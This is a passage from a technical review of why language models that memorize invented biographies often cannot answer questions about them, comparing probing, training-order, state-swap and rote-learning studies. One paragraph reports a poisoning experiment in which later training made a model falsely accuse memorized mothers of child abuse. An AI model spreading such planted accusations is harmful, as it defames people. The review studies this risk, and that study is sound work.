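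There is also a mathematical argument that a small model has room to store facts this way. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a model in which each subject's vector carries all its attributes, and either a small feed-forward network or one attention head per relation selects the right one. For N subjects and R relations, the vector needs 6R log N + 1 entries. For 100,000 people and six attributes, that is several hundred entries, fewer than the 768 in the small biography models. However, the construction treats each subject as a single token, while a name like Anya Briar Forger takes more than one.

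Zucchet and colleagues, who also traced when the route forms during training, accept that small models trained on these biographies store and use knowledge much as large models do. But Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their results show how recall works when it succeeds. The claim that recall fails because the attributes aren't attached to the name still depends on Allen-Zhu and Li's probes.

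### What the probes can and cannot establish

The probe evidence is correlational. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a probe being able to read a feature from a hidden state and the model using that feature to produce its output. Showing that the model uses the feature requires an intervention, such as changing the hidden state and checking whether the answer changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a hidden state may contain leftover information that later layers never use.

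The more serious worry in the biography experiments is that varied text could improve results on both the name probe and question answering without the first improvement causing the second. For example, varied text might lead statements and questions to produce similar internal representations. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible common cause by linking better recall to a larger set of parameters that both biographies and questions strongly influence.

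The agreement between the name probe and question accuracy is less surprising given how similar the two tests are. Both start with a nearly frozen pretrained model, identify the person only by name, and use examples from some people to learn how to read off facts about others. The name probe is close to a question without the question words, so the agreement is good evidence that the phrasing of the questions is not the obstacle, but weaker evidence about where the model has stored the fact.

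Failed probes are harder to interpret than successful ones. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) concludes that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation, partly because features that share the same dimensions can defeat a linear probe. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62 to 75 percent accurate when trained to tell black pieces from white ones, but 99 percent accurate when trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The first probes did poorly because they didn't match the form in which the model represented the information.

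The survey also reports that models can recall a relation accurately, such as which person runs a company, even when no simple linear map leads from the subject's hidden state to the answer. It notes that linear probes usually work best in the middle layers, while Allen-Zhu and Li probed only the last layer.

Another difficulty is that the position probe scores low even where the model has read more than enough to identify the person. By the word before Anya's major, the model has read her name, birth date, birth city and university, yet the probe for her employer scores 2.4 percent there. The low score cannot be due to the lack of a key that identifies her. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on fixed text looks up each fact only at the word where it has to predict it. If so, a low score early in a fixed biography partly reflects when the model looks up the fact, and doesn't by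 itself show that the name is useless as a key.

The birth date raises a similar problem. It comes first in every fixed biography, so the model has no earlier attribute to use in place of the name, yet it got two thirds of held-out people's dates wrong. The wording is probably the reason. Anya's date always follows the same few words, and the model may have learned to retrieve it from her name together with "was born on". That would fit the explanation, because her name alone would not be enough to retrieve the date, but the cause would be unrelated to how many people share a birth date.

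Allen-Zhu and Li partly answer the doubts about failed probes. They gave the position probe more freedom by adding a small trainable correction to the attention layers, but its accuracy on models trained on fixed text did not rise significantly. Fine-tuning on questions is an even more flexible test because it can change every weight, and it also failed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the failure of every attempted probe is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. The biography models can recite the information, so it must be somewhere in their weights. The principle therefore supports only the narrower claim that the name by itself does not bring the information into the hidden state.

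Nonlinear probes could test this claim more rigorously. Researchers are usually wary of them because, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) explains, a sufficiently powerful probe can solve the task itself, so its success shows little about the model. Invented biographies largely remove that objection. Anya's birth city is random with respect to her name, so no probe could work it out for a person it was not trained on unless the information came from the model. If a nonlinear probe succeeded on a model trained on fixed text, it would show that the name does bring up the fact, in a form that linear probes miss. The small correction to the attention layers was a step in this direction, but the data would allow a much more powerful probe.

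## Second explanation: statement and question must produce the same internal representation

The second explanation is that a model can extract a fact when statements and questions about it lead to similar hidden states just before the answer. When the model reads Anya Briar Forger's biography, it learns to produce "Meta Platforms" from the hidden state it has reached at that point. A question about her employer leads to another hidden state. If the two states differ too much, the model answers wrongly even though it has memorized the sentence. Most of the evidence comes from mixed training, which leaves the biographies unchanged and adds questions from the start.

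### Biographies and questions from the start

In their mixed training runs, Allen-Zhu and Li again used questions about only half of the people. Each training sequence contained either only biographies or only questions, and questions made up 80 percent of the tokens. Extractability was 86.6 percent with fixed biographies and 77.7 percent with one Llama-written biography per person. Two-stage training had given 9.7 and 10.0 percent. (Zhang and colleagues quote the first mixed result as 88.6 percent, but the original paper gives 86.6.)

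The model did better with mixed training even though it read the biographies less often. For the small model, both schedules ran for 80,000 steps of the same size. Only a fifth of the tokens in mixed training were biographies, so the model went through them about 108 times instead of 540. It still memorized them, with more than 99 percent accuracy on the attributes.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tracked the model's accuracy on biographies and questions during training, separately for the people with training questions and for the held-out people. The model first learned the answers to the training questions, and then its accuracy on the biographies of those people rose. Its accuracy on the biographies of the held-out people took noticeably longer to rise, and the model began to answer questions about them only after that.

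Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass the test, as when a student works through past exam questions and looks up the answers in the textbook. They consider it abnormal because people usually read the textbook first, so they turned to two-stage training.

The order makes sense because a question identifies a person only by name. To answer a question about Anya's birth city, the model has to connect Princeton to her name, and it can then use the same connection when it reads her biography. By the time the model learns the biographies of held-out people, it already has a method for finding facts from a name, and it seems to apply that method to them.

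Held-out accuracy rose with the share of questions in the training data, most clearly when the biographies had little variation. Allen-Zhu and Li see this as further evidence that the model learns from the questions first and connects the biographies to them afterwards. They note that the question-and-answer site StackExchange supplied only 2 percent of the tokens used to train Llama. An 80 percent share of questions is far higher than in ordinary practice, so the 86.6 percent accuracy may overstate what a realistic share would achieve.

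Once the training data included questions, varying the biographies made little further difference. Both explanations can account for this, so accuracy alone cannot show which is right. The questions may work because they force the model to attach facts to names, or because they force it to treat a statement and a question alike.

### Two-stage and mixed training in pretrained models

Zhang and colleagues, whose replication used pretrained Llama, Pythia and Qwen models, examined what the two schedules do inside a model. Their 10,000 people resemble those of Allen-Zhu and Li, but the cities and employers were generated by software, and a job and a blood type replaced the major and the city of work, so no attribute determines another. Both schedules used the same fixed biographies and 30,000 questions. Two-stage training used the biographies first and then the questions, while mixed training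 shuffled them together.

Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy on held-out people for each attribute in a short, non-peer-reviewed version of the paper for a Japanese conference in March 2026. The rows follow the order of the sentences in the biography.

| Attribute | Possible answers | Llama, two-stage | Llama, mixed | Pythia, two-stage | Pythia, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 78.9% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 57.3% |
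| Birth city | 200 | 47.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% | 61.4% |
| University | 300 | 21.7% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 58.3% |
| Job | 100 | 19.1% | 74.5% | 6.6% | 57.0% |
| Employer | 263 | 16.4% | 64.8% | 3.1% | 35.2% |
| Blood type | 8 | 31.3% | 51.3% | 19.7% | 24.2% |
| Average | | 35.9% | 74.7% | 10.5% | 48.9% |

In the two-stage Llama model, accuracy falls steadily from the birth date, which comes right after the name, to the employer four sentences later. Blood type is an exception, but it has only eight possible values, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. With mixed training, accuracy still declines, but much less steeply. The pattern is less regular in Pythia, whose two-stage model did better on the birth city than on the birth date.

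Forgetting explains little of the gap. After the question stage, the two-stage Llama model could still complete 97.2 percent of the attributes in the biographies, down from 98.7 percent before it. Pythia dropped further, from 99.8 to 88.7 percent, but that loss is small compared with its failure on almost nine questions in ten. The mixed runs were also longer than the two-stage runs for all three models. For Llama, the mixed run took 10,571 updates, compared with 7,220 for the two stages together. However, the two-stage Llama model had already learned the training questions perfectly, so more practice on them would probably not have helped it much.

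### Long statements, short statements and questions

To find out why distant attributes suffer most, Zhang and colleagues compared three inputs that lead up to a person's job. The long statement is the biography up to the word before the job, including the birth date, birth city and university. The short statement contains only the name and a phrase about the job, and the third input is the question.

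They recorded the hidden state h in the upper layers, after the attention step but before the feed-forward step, because the feed-forward step may already look up the answer. They then trained two linear probes to predict the first token of the job. One probe, W_QA, learned from question states and the other, W_BIO, from statement states. Comparing the accuracy (Acc) of different combinations of state and probe gives two measures:

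Δ_rep = |Acc(h_QA W_QA) − Acc(h_BIO W_QA)|

Δ_mech = |Acc(h_QA W_BIO) − Acc(h_QA W_QA)|

The first measure applies the question probe to both kinds of state and is large when the probe recovers the job much better from one than from the other. The second compares different probes on the same state, to check whether the model stores the job in a form that needs a different readout for statements and questions.

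With the long statement, Δ_rep was much larger in the two-stage model than in the mixed one. Δ_mech was fairly small in both, although the probes differed by about 20 points at layer 24 in the two-stage model. With the short statement, Δ_mech was close to zero and Δ_rep was below 10 points in both models. The model therefore processes a short statement and a question in much the same way, even after two-stage training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question format is not the main cause of the mismatch, which they blame on the length of the preceding text or the attribute's distance from the name.

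This also suggests that rewriting the questions as statements would not have fixed the two-stage model. It correctly answered only 19.1 percent of the job questions about held-out people, and the probe read the job about equally well from the short statement and the question. The model could recite a person's job after the first three sentences of the biography, but rarely after just the name and a phrase about the job.

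This result makes the second explanation similar to the idea that a fact must be attached to the person's name. The model's internal state just before the job in a long statement can reflect the competing keys that Allen-Zhu and Li blame, while its state at the end of a question cannot. The mismatch between these states may therefore be the same problem as the failure to attach the fact to the name. They would be separate problems if a long passage that says nothing about the person caused the same mismatch. Zhang and colleagues' comparison cannot test this because their long statement is both longer and more informative than the short one.

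### Measuring whether two states agree

Δ_rep is a crude way to compare hidden states because it compares accuracies over many people. If a probe were right about half of the people from their statements and about the other half from their questions, Δ_rep would be zero even though the states differ for everyone. In the revised paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the two states person by person.

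Their measure uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A hidden state also contains much that is irrelevant to the fact, such as traces of grammar and punctuation. The researchers therefore project both states into a smaller space that they consider relevant to recall. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span this space, the consistency of a person's two states is

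c = (Uᵀh_BIO · Uᵀh_QA) / (‖Uᵀh_BIO‖ ‖Uᵀh_QA‖)

As an invented example, suppose a hidden state has three entries and only the first two matter for recall. The last column then gives c.

| | Statement state | Question state | Cosine over all three entries | Cosine over the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | (3, 4, 10) | (4, 3, −10) | −0.61 | 0.96 |
| Person B | (3, 4, 10) | (4, −3, 10) | 0.80 | 0 |

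Over all three entries, person B's states are similar and person A's are nearly opposite. Over only the entries that matter for recall, person A's states are similar and person B's are not. If the model answered the question about person B wrongly, the mismatch in those entries would be a plausible cause.

Zhang and colleagues counted the samples whose c was above a set threshold. For the job attribute, 76 percent were above it after mixed training and 20 percent after two-stage training. In Pythia and Qwen, too, most samples had high consistency after mixed training and low consistency after two-stage training. They also computed an "inconsistency-induced failure ratio", meant to capture the wrong answers explained by a mismatch between the states. It tended to be higher for two-stage models.

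The researchers also tested which part of the input the model relies on. They trained probes on 90 percent of the biographies and tested them on the rest, using four versions of the input. When they cut the input down to a short "trigger" that leads into the attribute, the probes recovered more attributes from the mixed models than from the two-stage models. After mixed training, the words near the attribute are more often enough to recover it, while after two-stage training the model depends more on the earlier text. This fits the result for long and short statements.

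### Gradients and shared parameters

Zhang and colleagues trace the matching states back to the weight updates during training. Let g_s be the gradient of the loss on a statement about a person and g_q the gradient of the loss on a question about the same fact. A gradient is a list with one number per parameter, and training moves the parameters a small step η against it. To a first approximation, a step on the statement changes the loss on the question by

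ΔL_q ≈ −η g_s · g_q

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and learning the statement also improves the answer to the question, but if they are perpendicular, learning the statement has no effect on the answer. This alignment matters most for a held-out person, since the model never trains on questions about them.

In two-stage training, questions do not affect the weights while the model is storing the biographies. When training on questions begins, the loss on the biographies is already low and statements no longer contribute updates. In mixed training, statements and questions both update the weights throughout, which favors weights that work for both. Zhang and colleagues call the agreement between the two kinds of update gradient consistency. They describe *shared parameters*, those that statements and questions both strongly influence, as a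 by-product of this consistency.

To find the shared parameters, the researchers added up the updates each parameter received from statements and, separately, from questions, using 20 people to keep the computation manageable. They then kept the parameters that were among the 100 million with the largest totals for both kinds of text. These made up less than 2 percent of the model, and there were 1.2 times as many after mixed training as after two-stage training.

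Resetting the shared parameters to their values before fine-tuning lowered the mixed Llama model's accuracy on held-out people from 74.7 to 8.7 percent. The two-stage model's accuracy fell only from 35.9 to 29.2 percent. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen parameters had no comparable effect, but this is a weak control because those parameters probably changed little in training, whereas shared parameters are by definition ones that training strongly influenced. A better control would have reset parameters that only one kind of text had strongly influenced.

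In a second test, the researchers copied small sets of fine-tuned weights back into the original pretrained model and looked for the smallest set that restored most of its accuracy. For the mixed Llama model, 0.135 percent of the weights brought accuracy on held-out people to 69.9 percent. For the two-stage model, 0.18 percent brought it to 33.0 percent. When they reset the shared parameters first, accuracy fell to 11.7 and 5.4 percent, respectively. The mixed model lost more points, but both models lost about five sixths of the restored accuracy. This suggests that shared parameters are about equally important wherever recall succeeds, which makes them a less convincing explanation of why it succeeds more often after mixed training.

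More than 60 percent of the shared parameters in the attention layers are in a tenth of the attention heads, the units that determine which earlier positions the model draws on. Resetting these heads removed over 90 percent of the restored accuracy. One of them, in layer 21 of the mixed Llama model, attended to the "bl" in the name Alexandra Leblanc in both her biography and a question about her university, which the model answered correctly. In the two-stage model, the same head spread its attention more widely and behaved differently on the two inputs, and the model answered incorrectly. This is only one example, but it fits the evidence from ordinary models that later layers retrieve a fact from the position of the name.

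### Does the mismatch cause the failure?

Zhang and colleagues call consistent representations and shared parameters the main drivers of recall. The evidence for shared parameters at least comes from an intervention, in which they reset weights. But resetting weights removes much of what the model learned in fine-tuning, and it does not isolate the effect of agreement between the representations of the statement and the question.

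The link between low consistency and failure is partly built into the consistency score, because the researchers chose U partly by looking at which answers were right and which were wrong. For each person, they took the difference between the question state and the statement state. They favored directions in which this difference varied little among people whose job the question probe got right, and a lot among people whose job it got wrong. The results for the job attribute are concerning because the shares of samples above the threshold, 76 and 20 percent, almost match the Llama models' accuracy on job questions, 74.5 and 19.1 percent. Either consistency explains recall almost perfectly, or the score largely restates whether the model answered correctly.

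A direct test would change the hidden state but not the weights or the input. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, did this with simpler facts, mostly the capitals of invented countries. They first trained two copies of a pretrained model on 1,000 such facts. One copy trained only on statements, while the other trained on every fact in five forms, including a question, a dialogue and an instruction. Both copies then trained on 1,000 new facts, given only as statements in the form "The capital of X is Y." Jang and colleagues tested recall of the new facts in several forms, most of them absent from both copies' training. The results below are for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

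| Prompt | First trained on statements only | First trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies learned the new facts equally well, but only the copy previously trained on several forms could produce them after other prompts. Even that copy improved little on the last two prompts, which share no pair of adjacent tokens with the forms in its earlier training. The statements-only copy's accuracy on the list prompt, "- Capital of X:", stayed at zero even when it was trained four times as long on the new facts.

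Jang and colleagues then copied the hidden state just before the answer in the statement prompt to the same position in the list prompt. Accuracy in the statements-only copy rose from 0 to 96.3 percent. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the statement prompt from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. A random state of the same size did not restore accuracy, and neither did a swap at the position of the country's name.

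A state swapped in from a prompt about another country still restored 95.1 percent accuracy, and states from prompts about currencies and populations restored 94.6 and 92.8 percent. The state therefore mostly signals what kind of continuation to produce, and the model presumably still gets the country from where it appears in the prompt. Much of this signal lies along a single direction. Jang and colleagues took the difference between the states for prompts ending in "is" and prompts ending in a colon, using a neutral word in place of "capital". Adding this difference to the state for the list prompt raised accuracy from 0 to 92.1 percent.

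They also shifted the model's internal state during training. As the model learned the usual statements, they moved its state before the answer towards the state that another prompt produces, using a shift computed from different facts. They then tested the model without any shift on the prompt "The capital of X:", which they had not used to compute the shift. Accuracy rose from 2.4 to 94.3 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for a random shift. The effect was smaller in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, where accuracy was 48.2 percent without a shift, 72.2 percent with a random one and 99.3 percent with the targeted one. These are the clearest results for the second explanation, because the training text was identical in all conditions and only the internal state differed.

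### Two kinds of mismatch

Jang and colleagues found that the last few words of a prompt matter a great deal, but Zhang and colleagues found that it hardly matters whether the prompt is a short statement or a question. Differences in training probably explain this. Zhang and colleagues compared the formats after training their models on 30,000 questions. Jang and colleagues trained their statements-only model on a single sentence pattern for every new fact.

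Practice with a form also carries over easily from one set of facts to another. Jang and colleagues trained a model in its first stage on capitals matched to the wrong countries, and it later recalled new capitals 68.1 percent of the time on average across the list and colon prompts. The figure was 94.4 percent after practice with currencies and 1.2 percent after statements alone. The questions in the biography experiments could have the same effect. Questions about half of the people are enough to teach the model to treat a question like a statement, and it should then do so for everyone.

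If so, the question format cannot be what still blocks the two-stage biography models. The remaining mismatch comes from the text that precedes a fact in the biography. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, only the country's name precedes and identifies the fact, so the experiment does not test whether other attributes can take the name's place. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage before the prompt there did not change which prompts worked. This makes it less likely that distance alone causes the retrieval failure in the biographies, and more likely that the other attributes do, although the passage appeared only at test time and the facts were much simpler.

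A state swap in a biography model could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could take the model's internal state just before the job in one person's biography and put it at the end of a question about another person's job. If the model then named the second person's job, it would have stored the job under that person's name and lacked only the right kind of request. If it named the first person's job or gave another wrong answer, the name would probably not be enough to find the fact, as Allen-Zhu and Li claim.

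## Third explanation: the fact is stored and a route to it can be trained later

A model that can recite Anya Briar Forger's biography must store her employer somewhere in its weights. It may fail on questions only because it has no route from the question to the stored fact, and a little further training might then build one. Allen-Zhu and Li reject this explanation for fixed biographies. None of their fine-tuning settings worked, and they conclude that the model stores such knowledge in a "disorganized manner" that prevents extraction.

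Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence for a trainable route in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They made pretrained models learn invented facts by rote, with no hint of what the facts meant. A small amount of training on ordinary questions then made most of the facts retrievable.

### Memorizing pairs joined by a meaningless token

The facts are pairs of a subject and an object, 100 for each of five relations (author, capital, place of education, genre and mother). GPT-4 invented the subjects, and the researchers paired each with an object at random. For example, they made the real Polish town of Nowy Targ the capital of the imaginary country Kalindor.

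In the rote phase, the model reads lines such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross" 20 times. Each relation has its own [X], a new vocabulary entry that starts with a random vector. Nothing in the text indicates that Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother. In the prompt phase, the model trains for one pass on some of the same pairs in ordinary language, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" The loss covers only the answer. The researchers wrote or generated 20 prompts for each relation and kept ten for testing.

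The experiments mostly used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It had already trained on ordinary text, so unlike the small biography models, it understood English questions before the experiments began.

They scored the model in three ways. Generation accuracy counts an answer as correct if the object appears anywhere in the next 50 tokens. Multiple-choice accuracy requires the model to rank the right object above 99 others. The strictest measure is the probability that the object comes directly after the prompt.

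### How little later training is enough

After the rote phase alone, generation accuracy on the test prompts averaged 36 percent. The table shows how accuracy changed after one pass of the prompt phase.

| Pairs in the prompt phase | 1 training prompt | 2 prompts | 4 prompts | 8 prompts | 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 88% | 83% | 81% | 89% |
| 50 | 76% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
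| 100 | 79% | 94% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

With 50 pairs and one prompt, accuracy was 76 percent. Wu and colleagues describe this as accuracy on unseen facts, but according to their appendix, the test covered all 100 pairs, including the 50 from the prompt phase. Their probabilities for the 50 held-out pairs are better evidence. The probability of the right object rose from 18 to 79 percent with the training prompt but only from 0 to 17 percent with reworded prompts, so the model had learned to use the training prompt much better than its paraphrases.

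Seven other models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 1 to 14.7 billion parameters, also improved substantially with 50 pairs and one prompt. Some had already been instruction-tuned.

The researchers then varied how thoroughly the model had memorized the pairs, using the author relation.

| Passes in the rote phase | Accuracy with name and [X] | Pairs in the prompt phase | Passes in the prompt phase | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, test prompts |
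|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 50 | 1 | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 50 | 1 | 94% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 50 | 1 | 94% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 50 | 1 | 100% | 98% |
| 10 | 100% | 1 | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 8 | 100% | 76% |

More rote training helped even after the model could recite every pair. The probability of the right object after a test prompt rose from 41 percent at 6 passes to 69 percent at 20. Training on a single pair with a single prompt, repeated eight times, was enough for about 75 percent accuracy on reworded questions. More rote training also helped Llama2-7B. With one pair in the prompt phase, it reached 44 percent after 5 memorization passes and 81 percent after 20.

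Starting with rote learning also worked better than fine-tuning directly on the facts in plain English. With one wording per relation and all 100 facts, direct fine-tuning never got above 55 percent on the test prompts. It scored 52 percent after 110,000 training tokens, while the two-phase method reached 76 percent with about 105,000. With ten wordings, direct fine-tuning also passed 90 percent, but it needed 239,000 tokens.

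### What the name alone brings up

The researchers also prompted the model with only the subject's name. The table gives averages over five runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B with 50 pairs and one training prompt. Each cell shows the score after the rote phase, then the score after the prompt phase.

| Prompt | Probability of the object | Generation accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and [X] | 92% → 91% | 100% → 99% | 92% → 92% |
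| Name alone | 0% → 0% | 100% → 97% | 38% → 46% |
| Training prompt | 17% → 77% | 52% → 95% | 70% → 90% |
| Test prompts | 1% → 18% | 38% → 75% | 35% → 57% |
| Unrelated prompts | 0% → 0% | 3% → 26% | 17% → 21% |

Given only the name, the model assigns the object almost no probability. Wu and colleagues infer that it cannot predict the object from the subject and relies on [X] as an anchor for the relation. But in the rote phase [X] always comes right after the name, so a model that has learned this text perfectly gives [X] nearly all the probability there, leaving almost none for the object, however firmly it has linked the object to the name. When the model continues from the name alone, it writes the right object within 50 tokens every time, presumably after producing [X] itself. Even when it has to skip [X], it picks the right object from 100 options 38 percent of the time, compared with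 2 percent before training.

So the control shows that the model has not learned to say the object as soon as it reads the name, but it doesn't rule out that the fact is attached to the name. Only the name in the training line could identify the object, because the other 99 subjects of the relation share the same [X]. In Anya's fixed biography, by contrast, other attributes also identify her by the time the model reaches her employer. A probe on the last token of the name would show whether the hidden state already encodes the object there or only at [X]. Wu and colleagues collected hidden states for bare names, but only to see whether names group by relation.

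Another control removed [X] altogether, so that the model memorized each name followed directly by its object. Later training on questions then barely helped with the training prompt and did nothing for the test prompts. This counts against the idea that a fact only needs to be bound to the name. To predict the object right after the name, the model must carry the object in its last hidden state at that position, which is the condition that Allen-Zhu and Li's name probe tests. One possible reason for the failure is that a later position in the question can only read what earlier layers have computed at the name, and the object may appear there in too late a layer. The researchers attribute the failure to the lack of any signal that the pairs belong to a relation.

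The unrelated prompts put the name before small talk about the weather or the weekend, so the model should not answer them with the object. Generation accuracy on them still rose from 3 to 26 percent in the prompt phase. The model had apparently learned in part to produce the object that goes with a name, whatever the prompt asked. Since almost every name had just one object, this would also raise accuracy on the real test prompts, and may explain some of the 37-point gain there.

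### How the meaningless token gets a meaning

Wu and colleagues explain the result by saying that the prompt phase gives [X] the meaning of the real prompts. They measure the cosine similarity between the last layer's hidden state after "Gene Finley [X]" and its hidden state after a question about the same person. From the end of the rote phase to the end of the prompt phase, the similarity rose from 0.87 to 0.90 for the training prompt and from 0.58 to 0.71 for the test prompts. It stayed at 0.50 for unrelated prompts.

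They also measured how well the states group by relation, as the average similarity within a relation minus the average between relations. For prompts ending in [X], this rose from 0.058 before training to 0.191 after the rote phase and 0.258 after the prompt phase. Some grouping is inevitable because each relation's prompts all end in its own new token. The rise in the prompt phase is more informative because [X] does not appear in that phase.

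For the same reason, the real prompts may be what moved. The prompt phase changes the weights so that a question leads to the right object, and the state after [X] already did so. Training may do this most easily by moving the question's state closer to the state after [X]. The similarity score doesn't show which state moved. It also tracks recall poorly, since the training prompt's similarity rose by only 0.03 while the probability of the right object after that prompt rose from 17 to 77 percent. The researchers also compared whole hidden states, without the projection that Zhang and colleagues used, and, unlike Jang and colleagues, did not swap states between prompts. Their evidence that the alignment causes the recall is therefore indirect.

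A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that [X] acquired a meaning. After the prompt phase, the researchers had the model memorize 100 new facts per relation with the same [X] tokens. The model then gave the new objects high probability after real questions without any further training on questions, so it only had to learn the meaning of [X] once.

The meaning also carried over to other languages. After training on 50 pairs with ten English prompts, the model did well on questions translated into German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The probability of the right object was highest in English, followed by Spanish, German, Japanese and Chinese. Similarity explains only part of this, because the similarity between the prompt with [X] and the German questions rose from 0.61 to 0.88, but for Chinese it stayed at about 0.3 and the questions still worked. Recall failed when the researchers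 translated the names as well as the questions, so the route depends on the name in its original spelling. This is further evidence that the name is the key.

Later training can attach a harmful meaning just as easily. In one experiment, the model memorized 100 statements about who is whose mother, then trained on prompts claiming that 50 of the mothers were abusing their children. It extended the accusation to the other 50 and still answered the original question correctly. Wu and colleagues present this as a security risk. The result also shows that two routes to the same memorized pair can coexist, and that later training, which the model's owner may not control, determines what the model outputs through the second.

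### Components that store facts and components that read them out

Rote pairs are artificial, but work on how pretrained models use new facts describes a similar division between storage and retrieval. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, asked why a model that has just learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo can say that people in his city speak Japanese. They propose that fine-tuning stores the new fact as weight changes in "informative" components. Upstream components turn the prompt into a query that reaches the stored fact, and downstream components turn the result into an answer. They call the three groups together *extractive structures*. The upstream and downstream components can already do this before the model learns the new fact.

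To find the parts, they compared the model before and after fine-tuning. Let R be the log-probability of the right answer, W_C the old weights of a component C (a feed-forward layer or an attention head) and W′_C its new weights. The informative score is

I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

which is the gain from replacing only that component's weights. The downstream score keeps the old weights in C but feeds it the input it receives in the fine-tuned model. The upstream score measures how much more C's output matters once the later layers have their new weights. The researchers estimated all three with gradients, since testing every component separately would be slow.

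They ran this on the open model OLMo-7B with 20 invented people. One set of facts gives the place where each person lives, and the model must name the language spoken there. Another makes each person the mayor of a city, and the model must name the mayor of the city that contains a given landmark. For the residence facts, the informative components were mainly early and middle feed-forward layers at the name, much as Geva and colleagues found for ordinary recall. For the mayor facts, they were late layers at the end of the prompt.

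Feng and colleagues then froze some layers during fine-tuning, so that the model had to store the facts elsewhere. The scores below are the average rank of the right answer among about 20 options, where 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 9.5.

| Frozen layers | Residence, fact itself | Language of the city | Mayor, fact itself | Mayor of the landmark's city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
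| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

Whenever some layers could learn, the model recalled the facts perfectly, but whether it could draw conclusions from them depended on where it had stored them. Perfect recall therefore doesn't show whether a fact is stored where the model can use it for other tasks. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* copied selected fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model and found evidence of more than one path to a new fact. The model can retrieve the fact while reading the name or at the last position before the answer. Sometimes either path is enough, and sometimes the model needs both.

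### Why the fact has to come first

Feng and colleagues also asked how a model acquires the parts that read facts out. They hypothesize that it learns them when training presents consequences of facts it has already stored. The model can then either memorize a consequence as a separate fact or lower its loss by learning to derive it from the stored fact. If the consequence comes first in training, the model has no stored fact to derive it from.

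They tested this by giving each city a random animal and inventing two relations, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo-7B on dax facts and wug consequences for 80 people, with the facts first, the consequences first, or both mixed together. They then trained it on dax facts alone for 20 new people. The model learned the 80 people's facts and consequences in every order, but it inferred the new people's animals much better when the facts had come first or been mixed with the consequences than when the consequences had come first.

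A transplant of weights gave more direct evidence. The researchers trained one copy of the model on facts F and then on their consequences, and took the change in weights during the second step. They added this change to another copy that had learned different facts, F′, about the same people:

W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,consequences − W_F)

After the transplant, the average rank of the animals that follow from F′ improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 when the transplanted change came from training on the consequences alone. If the change had only recorded who goes with which animal, the second copy would have given the animals that follow from F. The change in weights had therefore carried over a method for getting from a stored city to an animal. It also carried over some memorized answers, since the average rank of the animals that follow from F improved from 8.55 to 3.30.

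These results have limits. The models drew conclusions only at certain learning rates. The effects were weaker in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models, where the transplant carried over more of the original answers. The consequences-first model also inferred some animals, which the hypothesis doesn't explain. Ranking 20 options is also an easy test. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that when models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on at least 100 new facts, they recalled 98 to 100 percent of them but answered only 8 to 18 percent of questions that chained facts together.

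The ordering result fits other evidence that a question teaches retrieval only when the answer is already well stored. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning on questions about poorly stored facts made models significantly less accurate than fine-tuning on questions about well-known ones. They also showed mathematically how such training can teach a model to ignore the subject's name and give a plausible generic answer, even when it has stored the right one. This may be why deeper memorization helped in the experiments with [X], since practice on a pair rewards looking up the name if the model knows the pair well and rewards guessing if it doesn't.

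If this explanation is right, two-stage training has the favorable order, since the model memorizes the biographies thoroughly before it trains on the questions. The 2023 fine-tuning sweep must then have failed for another reason, such as the way the model stored the facts.

### Which stored facts a later route can reach

Theory suggests that the examples used in later training also matter. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* proves, for its simplified model, that fine-tuning need not revisit every fact but must cover enough of the combinations of relation and sentence template in which pretraining stored the facts. The error on the remaining facts shrinks exponentially if coverage is sufficient, but they can stay inaccessible if it is too low. The one-pair result is surprising by comparison, but its rote phase used only one "template" per relation, [X]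 itself.

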